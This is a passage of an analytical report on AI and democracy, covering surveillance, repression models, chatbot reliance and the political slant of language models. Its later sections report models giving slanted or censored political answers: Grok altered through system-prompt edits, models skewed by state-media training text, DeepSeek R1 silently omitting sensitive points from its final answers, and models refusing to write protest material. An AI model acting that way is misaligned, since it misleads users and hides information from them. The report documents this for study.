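Chinese companies that won such contracts also became about three times as likely to start exporting. But Beraja and colleagues found only 176 export deals among 7,837 facial-recognition companies. China isn't the only seller, either. The study's sources list a German company equipping a bridge in China and Israeli technology used by Brazil's federal police.

More recent evidence comes from leaked files on the internet surveillance systems that China exports. Law (2026), in *China's AI-Empowered Censorship*, summarises an analysis of the files by the research group InterSecLab. The systems use AI to flag suspicious users and traffic patterns, and human analysts then review the alerts, adjust the sensitivity and decide how to respond.

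It is risky to infer a government's power from the surveillance technology it has bought. Cameras alone did nothing to reduce unrest in China, where the police also had national databases and trained staff. A poorer government that buys the cameras but can't pay analysts may get little for its money. Export counts therefore show where the technology is spreading, but not whether it has kept any buyers in power.

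### More arrests, less welfare

Xu tested his theory on the Golden Shield Project, a Chinese police system that predates modern AI. Its first phase connected population databases, identity checks in hotels and stations, and tools for monitoring the internet. Xu compared counties in about 40 prefectures that had completed this phase by the end of 2005 with counties in about 280 that finished later. Spending on police, prosecutors and courts grew by 4 to 12 per cent more in the counties that finished earlier, depending on the method.

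Security spending in each of those counties rose by about 29 million yuan relative to the others, while welfare spending fell behind by about 31 million yuan and agricultural spending by 10 million. Welfare spending still grew, but more slowly. The combined shortfall in welfare and agriculture exceeded the extra security spending, so Xu doubts that local governments were simply short of cash after paying the police.

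The second phase added street cameras in 660 pilot counties. Using a US congressional commission's list of political prisoners, Xu found that the number of prisoners nearly doubled in these counties compared with the others. The increase was about 0.1 prisoners per county per year, or roughly 60 a year across all the pilot counties, though the list probably misses many cases. By 2017, the difference had disappeared. Xu suggests that the police may already have arrested most dissidents, or that dissidents may have learned to hide.

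Both comparisons could be confounded. Xu identified the first group of prefectures from awards that the security ministry gave their police for excellent work, and such forces may have been about to expand anyway. In the pilot counties, cotton production fell by 12 per cent relative to other counties, which street cameras are very unlikely to have caused directly. Xu interprets the fall as a sign of reduced government support for farming. But the pilot counties may have been urbanising faster, which could also explain other differences between the two groups of counties.

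If Xu is right, surveillance makes an autocracy cheaper to run but could also put it in greater danger if the surveillance ever fails, because moderates who receive less from the government have less reason to support it.

### When the opposition has technology too

Phones help police track dissidents, but they also help dissidents organise. Dragu and Lupu (2020) model both effects in *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights*. In their model, the government chooses how much to spend on preventive repression, which means stopping opponents before they can mobilise. At the same time, the opposition chooses how much effort to put into organising.

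In their worked example, r is the probability that the government stops the opposition from organising, and p is the probability that the opposition, if it organises, brings down the government. The government therefore falls with probability p(1 − r). Effort lowers the government's payoff by r²/2t and the opposition's by p²/2t, where t is the level of technology, so better technology makes both repression and protest easier. Staying in power is worth 1 to the government, and removing it is worth 1 to the opposition.

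The government chooses r to maximise 1 − p(1 − r) − r²/2t, which gives r = tp. The opposition chooses p to maximise p(1 − r) − p²/2t, which gives p = t(1 − r). A more active opposition makes the government repress more, but more repression makes the opposition less active. Solving the two equations gives

r = t² / (1 + t²) and p = t / (1 + t²)

so the government falls with probability t / (1 + t²)². The table shows this probability at several levels of technology. It also covers technologies that lower the costs of only one side.

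| Level of technology, t | Helps both sides | Helps only the government | Helps only the opposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 22% | 64% | 16% |
| 0.58 | 32% | 40% | 23% |
| 1 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 8% | 11% | 22% |
| 4 | 1% | 4% | 16% |

When technology helps both the government and the opposition, it first makes the government less secure and then more secure. Past a certain point, the opposition expects so much repression that it makes less effort, even though organising has become easier. So even if people were right in 2011 that social media would bring down dictators, the same may not be true of AI.

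Even a technology that helps only the opposition leads to more preventive repression, because the government reacts to the greater threat. In the example, this technology also eventually makes the government safer. The rise and fall depend on the example's cost functions, but two of Dragu and Lupu's results hold more generally. Preventive repression increases in all three cases, and a technology that helps only the government always makes the government less likely to fall. A government that can choose which technologies to allow will therefore tend to last longer than one that can't.

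The model provides another explanation for the decline in open violence that Guriev and Treisman found in recent autocracies. A government that prevents protests has no crowds to suppress by force, even if it hasn't convinced anyone that it governs well.

Nobody can measure t, so we can't tell where a real country would be in the table. The model also assumes that more spending on repression always stops more opponents. In *Political survival in autocracies in the AI era*, Félix, Duarte and colleagues object that most economic models of autocracy leave out how little dictators, their allies and their opponents know. If the police spend the money arresting the wrong people, better technology may not help.

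### Why an autocrat's data mislead

The historian Yuval Noah Harari predicted in 2018 that AI would help autocracies by turning their wish to gather all information in one place from a weakness into a strength. In *Spirals of Delusion*, Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022) argue instead that AI can distort a dictator's decisions and make the dictator more dangerous.

Farrell (2023) argues in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* that officials whose careers depend on a statistic have a strong incentive to manipulate it, and that a system trained on false statistics will produce false conclusions. Bias in the system can then reinforce itself, as when software sends police to one district, they record more offences there, and the software sends them back. Democracies have this problem too, but their journalists, researchers and opposition politicians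 can expose it, whereas few people in an autocracy can safely say that the system is wrong.

Citizens also distort the data by misrepresenting their views or keeping quiet. The political scientist Eddie Yang calls the result the "authoritarian data problem". He tested it with ten million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network, and a Chinese company's model for detecting sensitive posts. According to Farrell, giving the AI more censored posts hardly improved it, because they contained few examples of what people might say in a crisis. Adding Chinese-language posts from Twitter, where people wrote more freely, improved it significantly. Yang reports in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* that AI censors less accurately as repression increases, especially during political crises.

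Free speech abroad can therefore help domestic censors. Law, a Hong Kong democracy activist and former legislator, advises Chinese people on Western platforms to write plainly, so that censors can't learn their coded language from those posts. He doubts that foreign data can fully solve the censors' problem, since people inside China use different slang and allusions. Human reviewers still judge the ambiguous cases, and he thinks it is unclear whether AI has made control much cheaper. A Taiwanese defence institute estimated that China spent 1,332 billion yuan on internal security in 2019, more than its official military budget of 1,190 billion.

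Anastasopoulos and Lian add that real organisers are rare, which creates a statistical problem. Suppose a system scans a million people, ten of whom are threats, and classifies 99 per cent of each group correctly. It will probably find all ten but also flag about 10,000 innocent people, so only about one flagged person in a thousand is a threat. The police will create new enemies if they act on every alert, but if they raise the threshold for an alert, they will miss some of the ten.

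### Would better AI solve the problem?

Most of the measurements are of older technology. Beraja and colleagues' record of unrest ends in 2020 and Xu's data end in 2017, before language models could read and summarise ordinary conversation well. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that even with much better AI, autocrats will still have to choose between false alarms and missed threats. In *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI*, Yang similarly argues that better algorithms, more computing power and more data will not be enough. Whether they are right depends on why the data are misleading.

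Better AI can greatly reduce the number of false alarms. A system that classifies 99 per cent of innocent people correctly would wrongly flag 10,000 out of a million, while one that classifies 99.99 per cent correctly would flag 100. The police could also use a cheap system to scan everyone and a better one to read the messages of those it flags. If each system wrongly flagged 1 per cent of innocent people, and their errors were unrelated, about 100 people would remain flagged. In practice, more would remain because some innocent messages, such as a student's dark joke, may look suspicious to both systems. The police also rarely learn which people would have organised a protest, so they have few reliable examples for training or testing either system. But a ruler who doesn't mind questioning several hundred innocent people to find ten organisers can still use an imperfect system.

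**Coded language.** A filter that looks for banned words will miss a new pun until someone adds it to the list. A language model can often infer an unfamiliar expression's meaning from context, so newer systems should catch more disguised criticism than Yang's results suggest. People can invent new expressions, but their readers have to understand them, and an expression that many people understand is easier for a model to learn.

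Monitoring posts doesn't reveal what people think if they stay silent. In November 2022, Chinese protesters held up blank sheets of paper, which contained no words to detect. To learn what silent people think, a government needs other evidence, such as private messages, searches and records of who meets whom. Collecting this evidence works best if people don't know about it. Law describes a user of the Chinese app WeChat who in 2025 sent a colleague a joke about Xi Jinping and immortality. The colleague never received it. People who have this experience learn that their private messages are monitored, and will be more careful in later ones.

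Deterrence and detection therefore conflict, because surveillance has to be visible to frighten people, who then reveal less. Xu suggests that governments can publicise a few arrests as a warning while hiding most of their surveillance. This might give them some of both benefits, but the more people they arrest, the harder it becomes to hide how they found them.

AI can expose false reports from officials if the ruler has information that the officials don't control. For example, a model could compare a governor's harvest figures with satellite images. But if the same officials run the system, AI only processes their false reports faster. In 2022, customers of rural banks in Henan tried to travel to protest about their frozen savings. Local officials reportedly stopped them by turning their Covid health codes red, which barred them from travelling. Anyone in Beijing who relied on the health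 codes would have mistaken the banking scandal for a disease outbreak.

Accurate information doesn't help if the ruler won't listen and nobody else can act on it. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* models a regime in which repression and bad decisions reinforce each other, and subordinates who know better can't prevent a disastrous choice. AI might give the ruler unwelcome facts that subordinates are afraid to report, but the people who build and adjust it would still have reason to fear punishment.

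Better AI mostly fixes the shortage of people to read what is collected and some of the false alarms, but it can't recover opinions that people never express or make a ruler accept bad news. An autocrat will probably get better at finding known opponents and people who communicate carelessly, but still be surprised when many people who had kept quiet act at once.

### Large protests under surveillance

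Two recent cases fit this pattern. China had one of the world's most extensive surveillance systems in November 2022, yet protests against Covid lockdowns broke out in several cities. The government lifted most restrictions within weeks, then detained some of the protesters. Anastasopoulos and Lian report that Iran's government installed AI-driven cameras to enforce its rules on women's dress after the protests that began in 2022. Many women kept defying the rules, and in January 2026 protests spread to all 31 provinces. The government survived by using extreme violence, which may have killed more than 30,000 people.

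Surveillance didn't prevent large protests in either case, but both regimes survived. The Chinese government made a concession and could find some of the participants afterwards. The Iranian government had forces willing to shoot. We also don't see the protests that surveillance prevented, so famous uprisings make surveillance look less effective than it is.

Surveillance can make an autocracy more stable even if it leaves the ruler badly informed. The net effect depends on whether it lowers the risk from movements the police can detect by more than it raises the risk from sudden crises. Suppose a regime has a 4 per cent yearly chance of falling to a movement that grows slowly enough for the police to notice, and a 1 per cent chance of falling to a sudden crisis. If surveillance halves the first risk but doubles the second, the total falls from 5 to 4 per cent. With these invented numbers,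 the regime would be worse off only if the risk from sudden crises more than tripled.

### When an elected government is watching

Helping an autocracy survive is different from helping an elected government become one, because an elected government still faces courts, journalists and elections it could lose. Arresting opposition organisers would be the kind of obvious violation that citizens can unite against, so such a government would gain more from quieter pressure on particular judges, legislators, donors and activists.

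Venezuela shows how such pressure can work even without AI. In 2004, Hugo Chávez's government identified several million voters who had tried to remove him from office, and distributed their names to officials through an easy-to-use program called Maisanta. Xu cites a study that found these voters' earnings then fell by 5 per cent and their employment rate by 1.3 percentage points. Xu treats Venezuela as an electoral autocracy, but Chávez first came to power in a free election. A government could use the same method while dismantling a democracy.

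Chávez's officials needed a list of signatures, but AI could produce a similar list from people's posts, donations and contacts. False alarms would also be a much smaller problem than in a search for dissidents, because opposition supporters aren't rare. If half the population supports the opposition and a system correctly classifies 90 per cent of people on each side, then 90 per cent of those it labels as opponents are opponents. A government that wants to deny jobs or permits to its rivals' supporters could therefore use a system far too inaccurate to find ten organisers among a million people.

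Some of the tools are already in use in the United States. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Democracy Dies in Data Centers*, an opinion essay, reports that two facial-recognition tools, Clearview AI and Mobile Fortify, have been used to identify and punish protesters. It adds that Palantir's software can combine government records with commercial data on the same people. The essay doesn't measure whether this has discouraged anyone from protesting or weakened the opposition. The Chinese studies can't show whether it has those effects in the United States, because Chinese police don't have to worry that a court will stop them or that voters will replace their superiors.

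Such limits can make a difference. After Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance in 2013, Congress restricted it in 2015. In Russia, the Moscow metro's surveillance system identified the activist Nikolay Glukhin after a one-man protest in 2019. He won his case at the European Court of Human Rights in 2023, but by then Russia no longer recognised the court's authority.

The danger to a democracy therefore depends partly on whether an elected leader weakens the courts and the press before using surveillance politically. While they are independent, they can expose and restrict such surveillance. Once they are weakened, the leader can target opponents with systems that earlier governments built to catch criminals, much as the Nazis used the radio stations they inherited from the Weimar Republic in 1933.

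## Reliance on AI systems for political knowledge

If a government or company altered a chatbot's political answers, people might not notice, because each user sees only their own conversations. When the Nazis took over radio stations, by contrast, anyone with a radio could hear the change. The danger of slanted answers depends on how many people rely on AI systems for political knowledge, and on whether they could detect the slant and switch to other sources.

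### Using a source and depending on it

People can use a source without depending on it. They depend on it more when they are less able to notice if it became slanted, or less able to switch to another source if they did notice.

| Source | Could users notice a slant? | Could they switch? |
|---|---|---|
| Newspaper | Fairly easily, since everyone reads the same edition and rivals can quote it | Yes, if independent papers exist |
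| Search engine | Partly, since users see several sources but not those ranked too low to appear | Yes, if the law allows rivals |
| Chatbot | With difficulty, since it merges its sources into one answer that can differ between users | Yes, if the law allows rivals, though a new chatbot won't know the user's history |

Journalists and researchers can notice a slant on users' behalf. But researchers usually test chatbots through a developer interface, and a chatbot that remembers earlier conversations may answer its real users differently. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes an audit that avoided this problem. Just before the American midterm elections, 160 people in five states put political questions to their own ChatGPT accounts, with memory on and with it off. Two AI models then rated each answer's slant without knowing which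 setting had produced it.

With memory on, the answers moved towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations, roughly a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale. ChatGPT recommended a candidate outright in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. These results are preliminary and the shift is tiny, but a test without users' histories would have missed it.

### How many people rely on AI

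YouGov surveyed almost 100,000 people in 48 markets for the Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2026*. The report's chapter *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that weekly use of chatbots for news rose from 7 to 10 per cent in a year, with the fastest growth in parts of Asia, Africa and Latin America, and in southern and eastern Europe. Weekly use in South Korea doubled to 14 per cent, according to Lee's article on chatbots and elections, *AI 챗봇 선거 정보, 틀린 답보다 빠진 답이 문제다* (2026).

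The Pew Research Center's American figures come from *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026), *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026), and *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026). The British figure comes from a survey in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025).

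| Place and year | Behaviour | Share of adults |
|---|---|---|
| 48 markets, 2026 | Use a chatbot for news each week | 10% |
| 48 markets, 2026 | Have AI as their main source of news | 1% |
| United States, 2026 | Get news from chatbots at least sometimes | 15%, up from 9% in 2025 |
| United States, 2026 | Used a chatbot for information about the midterms | 8% |
| United States, 2026 | See AI summaries in search results at least sometimes | 77% |
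| United Kingdom, 2024 | Asked a chatbot for political information relevant to their vote | 13% of eligible voters |

Survey estimates depend heavily on the wording of the question. The Algorithms+Elections Project cites another survey in which 40 per cent of American adults had used AI for election information. Press Gazette reports that the Reuters survey found no rise in the use of chatbots for news in Britain or the United States, whereas Pew found a clear increase in the United States. Pew asked its question in August, after the Reuters report came out, and also counted less regular use.

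On any of these measures, few people depend on chatbots for news, but some already use them to judge other sources. Lee found that 71 per cent of the Americans who asked chatbots about the midterms wanted to check something they had heard or read elsewhere. That is about 6 per cent of all adults. The Reuters Institute found that a third of people who use chatbots for news ask them how reliable a source is, and that this use ranks highly in Hong Kong and Turkey, where the press is not free. If a chatbot became slanted, these users would lose their means of checking other sources as well as a source of news.

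Users notice some mistakes. Haner reports that 57 per cent of Americans who get news from chatbots see inaccurate information there at least sometimes. Omissions are harder to spot, because a voter who has never heard of a candidate won't notice that the name is missing. Lee describes an audit by States United, a non-profit organisation, in which ChatGPT made no factual errors about the 2026 elections but left out the list of candidates in 89 per cent of its answers about races for governor.

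### State media in the training data

Language models learn from huge amounts of text, mostly from the web, and governments publish a lot of it. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports six studies that tested whether this affects the models' answers.

The researchers first searched an open collection of training text for passages matching articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. About 3.1 million Chinese-language documents matched, or 1.64 per cent, which is 41 times as many as came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents mentioning some political leaders and institutions, the share reached 24 per cent. Commercial models had probably been trained on such text too, because when given the first half of a distinctive phrase from state media, they completed it correctly 3 to 10 per cent of the time.

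The researchers then gave Llama 2, an open model, extra training on scripted news. After 6,400 articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's nearly 80 per cent of the time. Ordinary Chinese web text had a similar but weaker effect. When asked in Chinese whether China was an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while the version trained on the most scripted news answered no.

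To test commercial models, Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in Chinese and English. Nine people compared the answers without knowing which was which, and judged the Chinese one more favourable to China's government in 75 per cent of pairs. For questions unrelated to China, the figure was about 50 per cent, as expected by chance. The 75 per cent figure measures how often the Chinese answer was judged more favourable, not how much more favourable it was. When an AI model did the judging, the gap was larger for GPT-4o, a stronger model, than for GPT-3.5.

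Finally, they compared 37 countries whose main language is rarely spoken elsewhere. The less free a country's press, the more favourable answers about its government tended to be in its own language compared with English. Other differences between countries could explain part of this pattern, but the retraining experiment shows that state media can cause such a slant.

The problem may be worse in languages with little text online. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) found that state media make up as much as 17.8 per cent of web data in Uyghur. Developers can try to remove such material, and *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model whose developers did so with Russian state propaganda. But blocking known state websites would not be enough, at least in Chinese, because only 12 per cent of the matching documents that Waight and colleagues found came from known government or news sites,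 and the rest had spread elsewhere on the web.

### Censorship by law

China also controls its own models directly. Since August 2023, its rules have required generative AI to uphold "core socialist values", and companies must pass a security assessment before offering the public a service that could influence opinion. By November 2025, 611 services had registered with the regulator, according to CEIAS, a research institute.

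Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese models and five American ones, usually 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, the Chinese models refused to answer between 10 per cent (ChatGLM) and 60 per cent (BaiChuan) of the time, with DeepSeek at 36 per cent. The American models refused at most 3 per cent of the time. DeepSeek also gave completely inaccurate answers about 22 per cent of the time, while the American models it was compared with did so 6 to 10 per cent of the time. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist.

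Several comparisons suggest that regulation is an important cause:

- The gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, so it doesn't just reflect weaker technology.
- Each model refused more often in Chinese than in English, but this difference was smaller than the one between Chinese and American models. Training text therefore can't explain everything.
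- ChatGLM, the Chinese model that refused least, was the only one released before the rules took effect. It also came from a university setting, which may have mattered.

*Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) examined censorship in DeepSeek's R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before answering. In this audit, R1 rarely refused outright, but it often left sensitive material from its reasoning out of its final answer, especially when a question mentioned the Chinese government or calls to mobilise. A refusal at least alerts users that something is missing, but users who read only R1's final answer would not notice these omissions.

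*What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 Western, Chinese and Russian models by asking them about political figures in each of the six official languages of the United Nations. It found censorship in models from all three groups, in the form of refusals or selective omissions. The censorship was mostly suited to each provider's home audience.

For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, asked ten American and Chinese models for flyers and poems criticising governments and leaders. On average, the models refused 34 per cent of requests about countries with restrictive speech laws, such as Thailand and Saudi Arabia, but only 14 per cent of requests about freer countries. The board sent its requests from Australia, where those restrictive laws don't apply. It couldn't determine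 why the refusal rates differed. The models may have learned the restrictions from their training data, or their developers may have made them cautious about protest in dangerous places.

### Changes by owners

A company can also change its model's political answers on its own initiative. The quickest way is to edit the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. The best-documented case is Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes how the Times asked Grok 41 political questions under the different system prompts xAI had used between May and July 2025.

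By 11 July, more than half of the answers had moved to the right. The May version gave no verdict on which side had been more violent since 2016, while a July version named the left. A version for businesses that lacked these instructions gave more neutral answers, so the instructions probably caused much of the shift. But they gave only imprecise control over the political slant of the answers. About a third of the answers moved to the left, according to FlowingData (2025), mostly on social issues such as abortion.

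Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that in February 2025, a new instruction briefly stopped Grok from naming Musk or Donald Trump as prominent spreaders of misinformation. After users found the instruction, xAI blamed an employee and reversed the change. In May, according to The Decoder, one employee added material about "white genocide" in South Africa without approval, and Grok repeated it in public until xAI removed it. So it takes very few people to change what a popular chatbot tells its users. Users noticed these changes quickly, partly because they were clumsy. If a company made small changes during training instead, there would be no instruction for anyone to find.

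By 2026, models from different companies could give opposite political advice. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) describes a test in which the research studio Convovo told two models to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 midterm races. Grok chose the Republican in 92 per cent of its answers, and OpenAI's GPT chose the Democrat in 97 per cent. The test doesn't show that either company intended this result. It also exaggerates what voters see, because it forbade the models to hedge and used a developer interface. In the Princeton audit, ChatGPT almost never recommended a candidate to users.

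### What people learn from chatbots

Chatbots can also make citizens better informed. Luettgau and colleagues asked 1,147 people in Britain to research political issues such as immigration and climate change, using either a chatbot or an ordinary internet search. Both groups came to believe more true statements and fewer false ones. This improvement was 0.26 on the scale of the researchers' statistical model, and the difference between the groups was only 0.02 (95 per cent interval −0.09 to 0.13). The chatbot users finished 6 to 10 per cent sooner.

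In a second experiment, with 1,711 people, the researchers secretly told GPT-4o to argue for one side or to agree with whatever the user already believed. Neither instruction made participants less accurate than those who used the normal version. People researching a particular question may be harder to mislead than those in the persuasion experiments, who had agreed to discuss their opinions. But the sessions were short, and none of the models was known for a strong political slant.

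American studies broadly agree that people can learn about political issues from chatbots. Taylor and Richey, in *AI chatbots and political learning*, found that people learned roughly as much about crime rates and vaccine safety from ChatGPT as from Google. Ash, Galletta and Opocher built a chatbot from California's official voter guide and compared it with a digital version of the guide during the 2024 referendums. Voters with the chatbot answered in-depth questions better and were less overconfident. But Jaidka and Furniturewala, in *Chatbot-guided Search delivers Low-Relevance News*, warn that searching with a chatbot can widen gender gaps in political knowledge.

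Unlike the audits, these experiments measure how well chatbots inform people. A reasonably honest chatbot does this about as well as a search engine, so replacing search engines with such chatbots need not harm democracy. The experiments don't show how well people would cope if a chatbot they had trusted for years began to omit information.

Competition between chatbots offers some protection against slanted answers, but only to users who compare them. A user who put the same question to Grok and ChatGPT would often see that at least one answer was slanted. But a user who likes hearing that their own party is right may choose the chatbot that agrees with them, which gives competing companies a reason to slant their answers.

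Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, protect users in another way, because neither a government nor the developer can change a copy already on someone's computer. But that copy may still be censored. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research showing that DeepSeek's R1 keeps some of its censorship when people run it themselves, and passes it on to smaller models trained on its answers. People with the right skills can retrain an open model to remove such restrictions, but most users will take the version they are given. Pan and Xu warn that companies outside China could unknowingly spread Chinese censorship by building products on Chinese models.

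### What happens to journalism

Independent journalism is one of the main ways people find out that an AI system is wrong. If AI also weakens journalism, relying on AI could make its slant harder to detect, which could lead to more reliance. The evidence is stronger for some of these steps than for others.

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| AI answers reduce visits to news sites | Measured for visits to websites in general, after Google searches |
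| Fewer visits reduce publishers' income | Inferred from publishers' reliance on advertising and subscriptions |
| Lower income leads to less independent reporting | Inferred from the cost of reporting |
| Less independent text makes AI answers more slanted | Partly tested, by retraining Llama 2 on state media |
| Readers are less able to notice the slant | Inferred, since they have fewer other sources |

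*Google users are less likely to click on links* (Lieb, 2025) found that, in searches from March 2025, people clicked on fewer links when an AI summary appeared. The evidence that chatbots also reduce clicks is weaker. In a Reuters Institute survey of 27 markets, 4 per cent of people said they always or often click through to news sources from chatbots, compared with 19 per cent from search engines. But only 9 per cent use chatbots for news at all, so nearly half of those users say they regularly click through, though they may exaggerate how often they do.

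Publishers' efforts to protect their income as they lose readers could make the fourth step worse. If they put articles behind paywalls or block AI companies from collecting them, models have less independent reporting to learn from. State-owned outlets don't need to earn money from readers, and Waight and colleagues note that they often leave their articles free. Propaganda could therefore make up a larger share of the next model's training data.

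Even if every step is real, reliance on AI need not keep growing. Suppose it rises by 10 percentage points, and the resulting loss of journalism pushes another 2 points of the population towards AI. If each further round is a fifth as large as the one before, the total rise is limited to 10/(1 − 0.2) = 12.5 points. A small increase would grow until nearly everyone relied on AI only if each round were at least as large as the last, which would make heavy reliance an attractor in its own right. Some forces also counter this growth. People may return to newspapers if chatbots become less accurate, and AI companies may pay for the fresh reporting they need.

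### Would a few providers make a democracy easier to capture?

An elected leader who wants to control political information would rather deal with a few AI companies than with hundreds of newspapers. In Edmond's model, more information helps a government that can bias it with little effort, and a single change to a popular chatbot reaches all its users with almost no extra effort.

The number of AI companies may matter less than who can give them orders. China has hundreds of registered AI services, but one regulator approves them all, so a user who switches services still gets answers that the government allows. A democracy with only four providers could be safer if its courts protected them from political pressure. It would be most exposed if a leader could threaten all four at once, for example through licences or government contracts, and the companies chose to change their answers slightly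 rather than fight in public.

For now, controlling a country's chatbots would achieve less than controlling its television once did. Only 1 per cent of people in the Reuters survey get their news mainly from AI, whereas NTV reached most Russians, who had few alternatives. AI summaries in search results are a more attractive target because 77 per cent of American adults see them at least sometimes, including many who never chose to use a chatbot. However, most searches have nothing to do with politics.

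### Would foreign models make an autocracy harder to seal?

A Chinese citizen who could use ChatGPT freely would learn things that domestic models withhold. The GPT models that Pan and Xu tested in Chinese almost never refused their questions about dissidents, protests and censorship. But China began blocking ChatGPT in February 2023, three months after its launch. Some people get around the block, though Chen and Yang's experiment with students in Beijing suggests that few would do so for political news.

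Foreign models also repeat some of the regime's own views. A person who asks an American model about the Chinese government in Chinese tends to get a more favourable answer than someone who asks in English. This helps the regime most with people who speak only Chinese and can't compare the answers. If the Oversight Board's results hold for ordinary chatbots, a model may also refuse to write a flyer for someone who decides to protest.

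Foreign models could matter more in electoral autocracies that still allow them. Where the government controls most of the press, even a somewhat slanted foreign chatbot may be more independent than domestic news, and people in Turkey already use chatbots to judge how much to trust their media. Such a government can block foreign services, as China did, but that would anger people who use them for work or school and have no interest in politics. It could also let the companies stay in the market in exchange for small changes that citizens would find much harder to notice than a block.

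## Whether information decides if a democracy survives

Persuasion, surveillance and reliance on chatbots could all affect governments but still matter little compared with the other things that end democracies. The fifth premise of the argument about AI is that their effect is large by comparison. Two rival explanations give information a smaller role. In one, ambitious leaders end democracies when institutions fail to stop them, whatever the public thinks. In the other, democracy lasts only while rulers need ordinary people's work, taxes and military service.

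### Leaders who surprised their voters

*Democracy Erodes from the Top* (Bartels, 2023) argues that Europeans did not turn against democracy and then elect leaders to end it. If democracies eroded that way, anything that shaped public opinion could decide whether they survived. Support for right-wing populist parties in Europe grew only modestly, according to IIEA's summary of a talk about the book. Hungarians in 2010 and Poles in 2015 voted for a change of government and learned only afterwards how far the winners meant to go, which Bartels calls "illiberalism by surprise".

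In *Misunderstanding Democratic Backsliding*, Carothers and Hartnett (2024) looked for the same pattern in twelve countries, including Brazil, India, Turkey and the United States. Only three winners of the crucial elections had openly promised antidemocratic actions: Rodrigo Duterte in the Philippines, Donald Trump in the United States in 2016 and Jair Bolsonaro in Brazil. Most of the others campaigned as reformers. In Tunisia, Kais Saied promised recall elections and more power for local government, while his opponent had been close to the country's former dictator. A voter who cared about democracy could reasonably have chosen Saied, who suspended parliament two years later.

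Carothers and Hartnett also tested the common idea that voters give up on democracy when it fails to make them better off. In the five years before the crucial elections, income inequality fell in eight of the twelve countries and was roughly stable in the rest. Poverty fell in nine. Only Brazil, Hungary and Tunisia had a major economic downturn. But the study includes only countries that backslid. Poverty may have fallen as often, or more often, in democracies that didn't backslide, so the study can't show which conditions raise the risk.

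Better information might have prevented some of the surprises. Jarosław Kaczyński, the leader of Poland's Law and Justice party, had praised Orbán's model and said he wanted to copy it, but the party kept this out of its 2015 campaign. A voter who asked a good chatbot about Kaczyński's record could have learned this. In Tunisia there was much less to find. In the three countries where candidates made threats openly, they won anyway. This fits Graham and Svolik's finding that voters recognise undemocratic behaviour but often care more about other things.

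Information also affects how well voters think the country is doing. Duterte made a fairly minor drug problem look like a national emergency. In El Salvador, violent crime helped Nayib Bukele win in 2019, although murders had fallen significantly over the previous three years. A candidate who can make the country seem to be failing may win without persuading anyone to give up on democracy. AI-generated videos could help candidates create that impression, but Duterte and Bukele didn't need them.

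### What lets a leader keep going

Winning an election doesn't by itself let a leader dismantle a democracy. Haggard and Kaufman (2021), in *The Anatomy of Backsliding*, studied sixteen countries and found three common elements:

- Polarization divides the country into hostile camps, so supporters come to see the opposition as traitors and accept measures they would once have rejected.
- The leader's party controls the legislature, which then stops checking the executive. Brazil was the main exception.
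- The leader moves in small steps, and each one makes the next easier. Opponents struggle to agree on when the government has crossed a line.

Information plays a role in the first and third elements. Media that make each side fear the other could increase polarization, and citizens who can't tell what has changed will find it hard to react together. Haggard and Kaufman also found that the media and the courts are typically early targets in countries that end up as autocracies. Leaders presumably try to control the press because they think it makes a difference.

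The second element depends more on electoral rules and party discipline. Orbán could rewrite Hungary's constitution because he won two thirds of the seats in 2010. In Hungary's current parliament of 199, that takes 133 seats. A persuasion campaign that gains a fraction of a percentage point would rarely matter, but it could have large consequences if other conditions had already brought a party within one seat of that threshold.

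### Inequality

Rau and Stokes (2024), in *Income inequality and the erosion of democracy in the twenty-first century*, compared 92 countries from 1995 to 2020 and found 23 periods of democratic erosion. They define erosion as occurring when the incumbent weakens both the checks from voters and civil society and those from courts and legislatures.

Democracy was more likely to be eroding in countries with more unequal incomes. The table shows inequality as the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same income and 100 if one person has all of it.

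| Country | Gini coefficient, 2017 | Predicted chance of being in a period of erosion in a given year |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 26.4 | 4% |
| United States | 38.4 | 8.4% |
| South Africa | Highest of the democracies studied | 31% |

Rau and Stokes found the same association when they used wealth inequality instead of income inequality, and it held in more than 100 statistical models. A democracy's age gave no protection, and national wealth gave less than equality did. Treisman had found that both age and income protect democracies, but he counted breakdowns, including coups. Rau and Stokes left out democracies that fell to coups and included declines that stop well short of autocracy. Age may therefore protect democracies from coups but not from being weakened by their elected leaders.

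These results are hard to reconcile with those of Carothers and Hartnett, who found inequality falling before most of their crucial elections. A country can be very unequal while becoming less so, which explains part of the difference. But Rau and Stokes also compared each country with itself over time, and still found that erosion was associated with higher inequality. The two studies cover different countries and periods, and their disagreement is unresolved. Schechtl (2025) calls the research on inequality and democratic erosion inconclusive.

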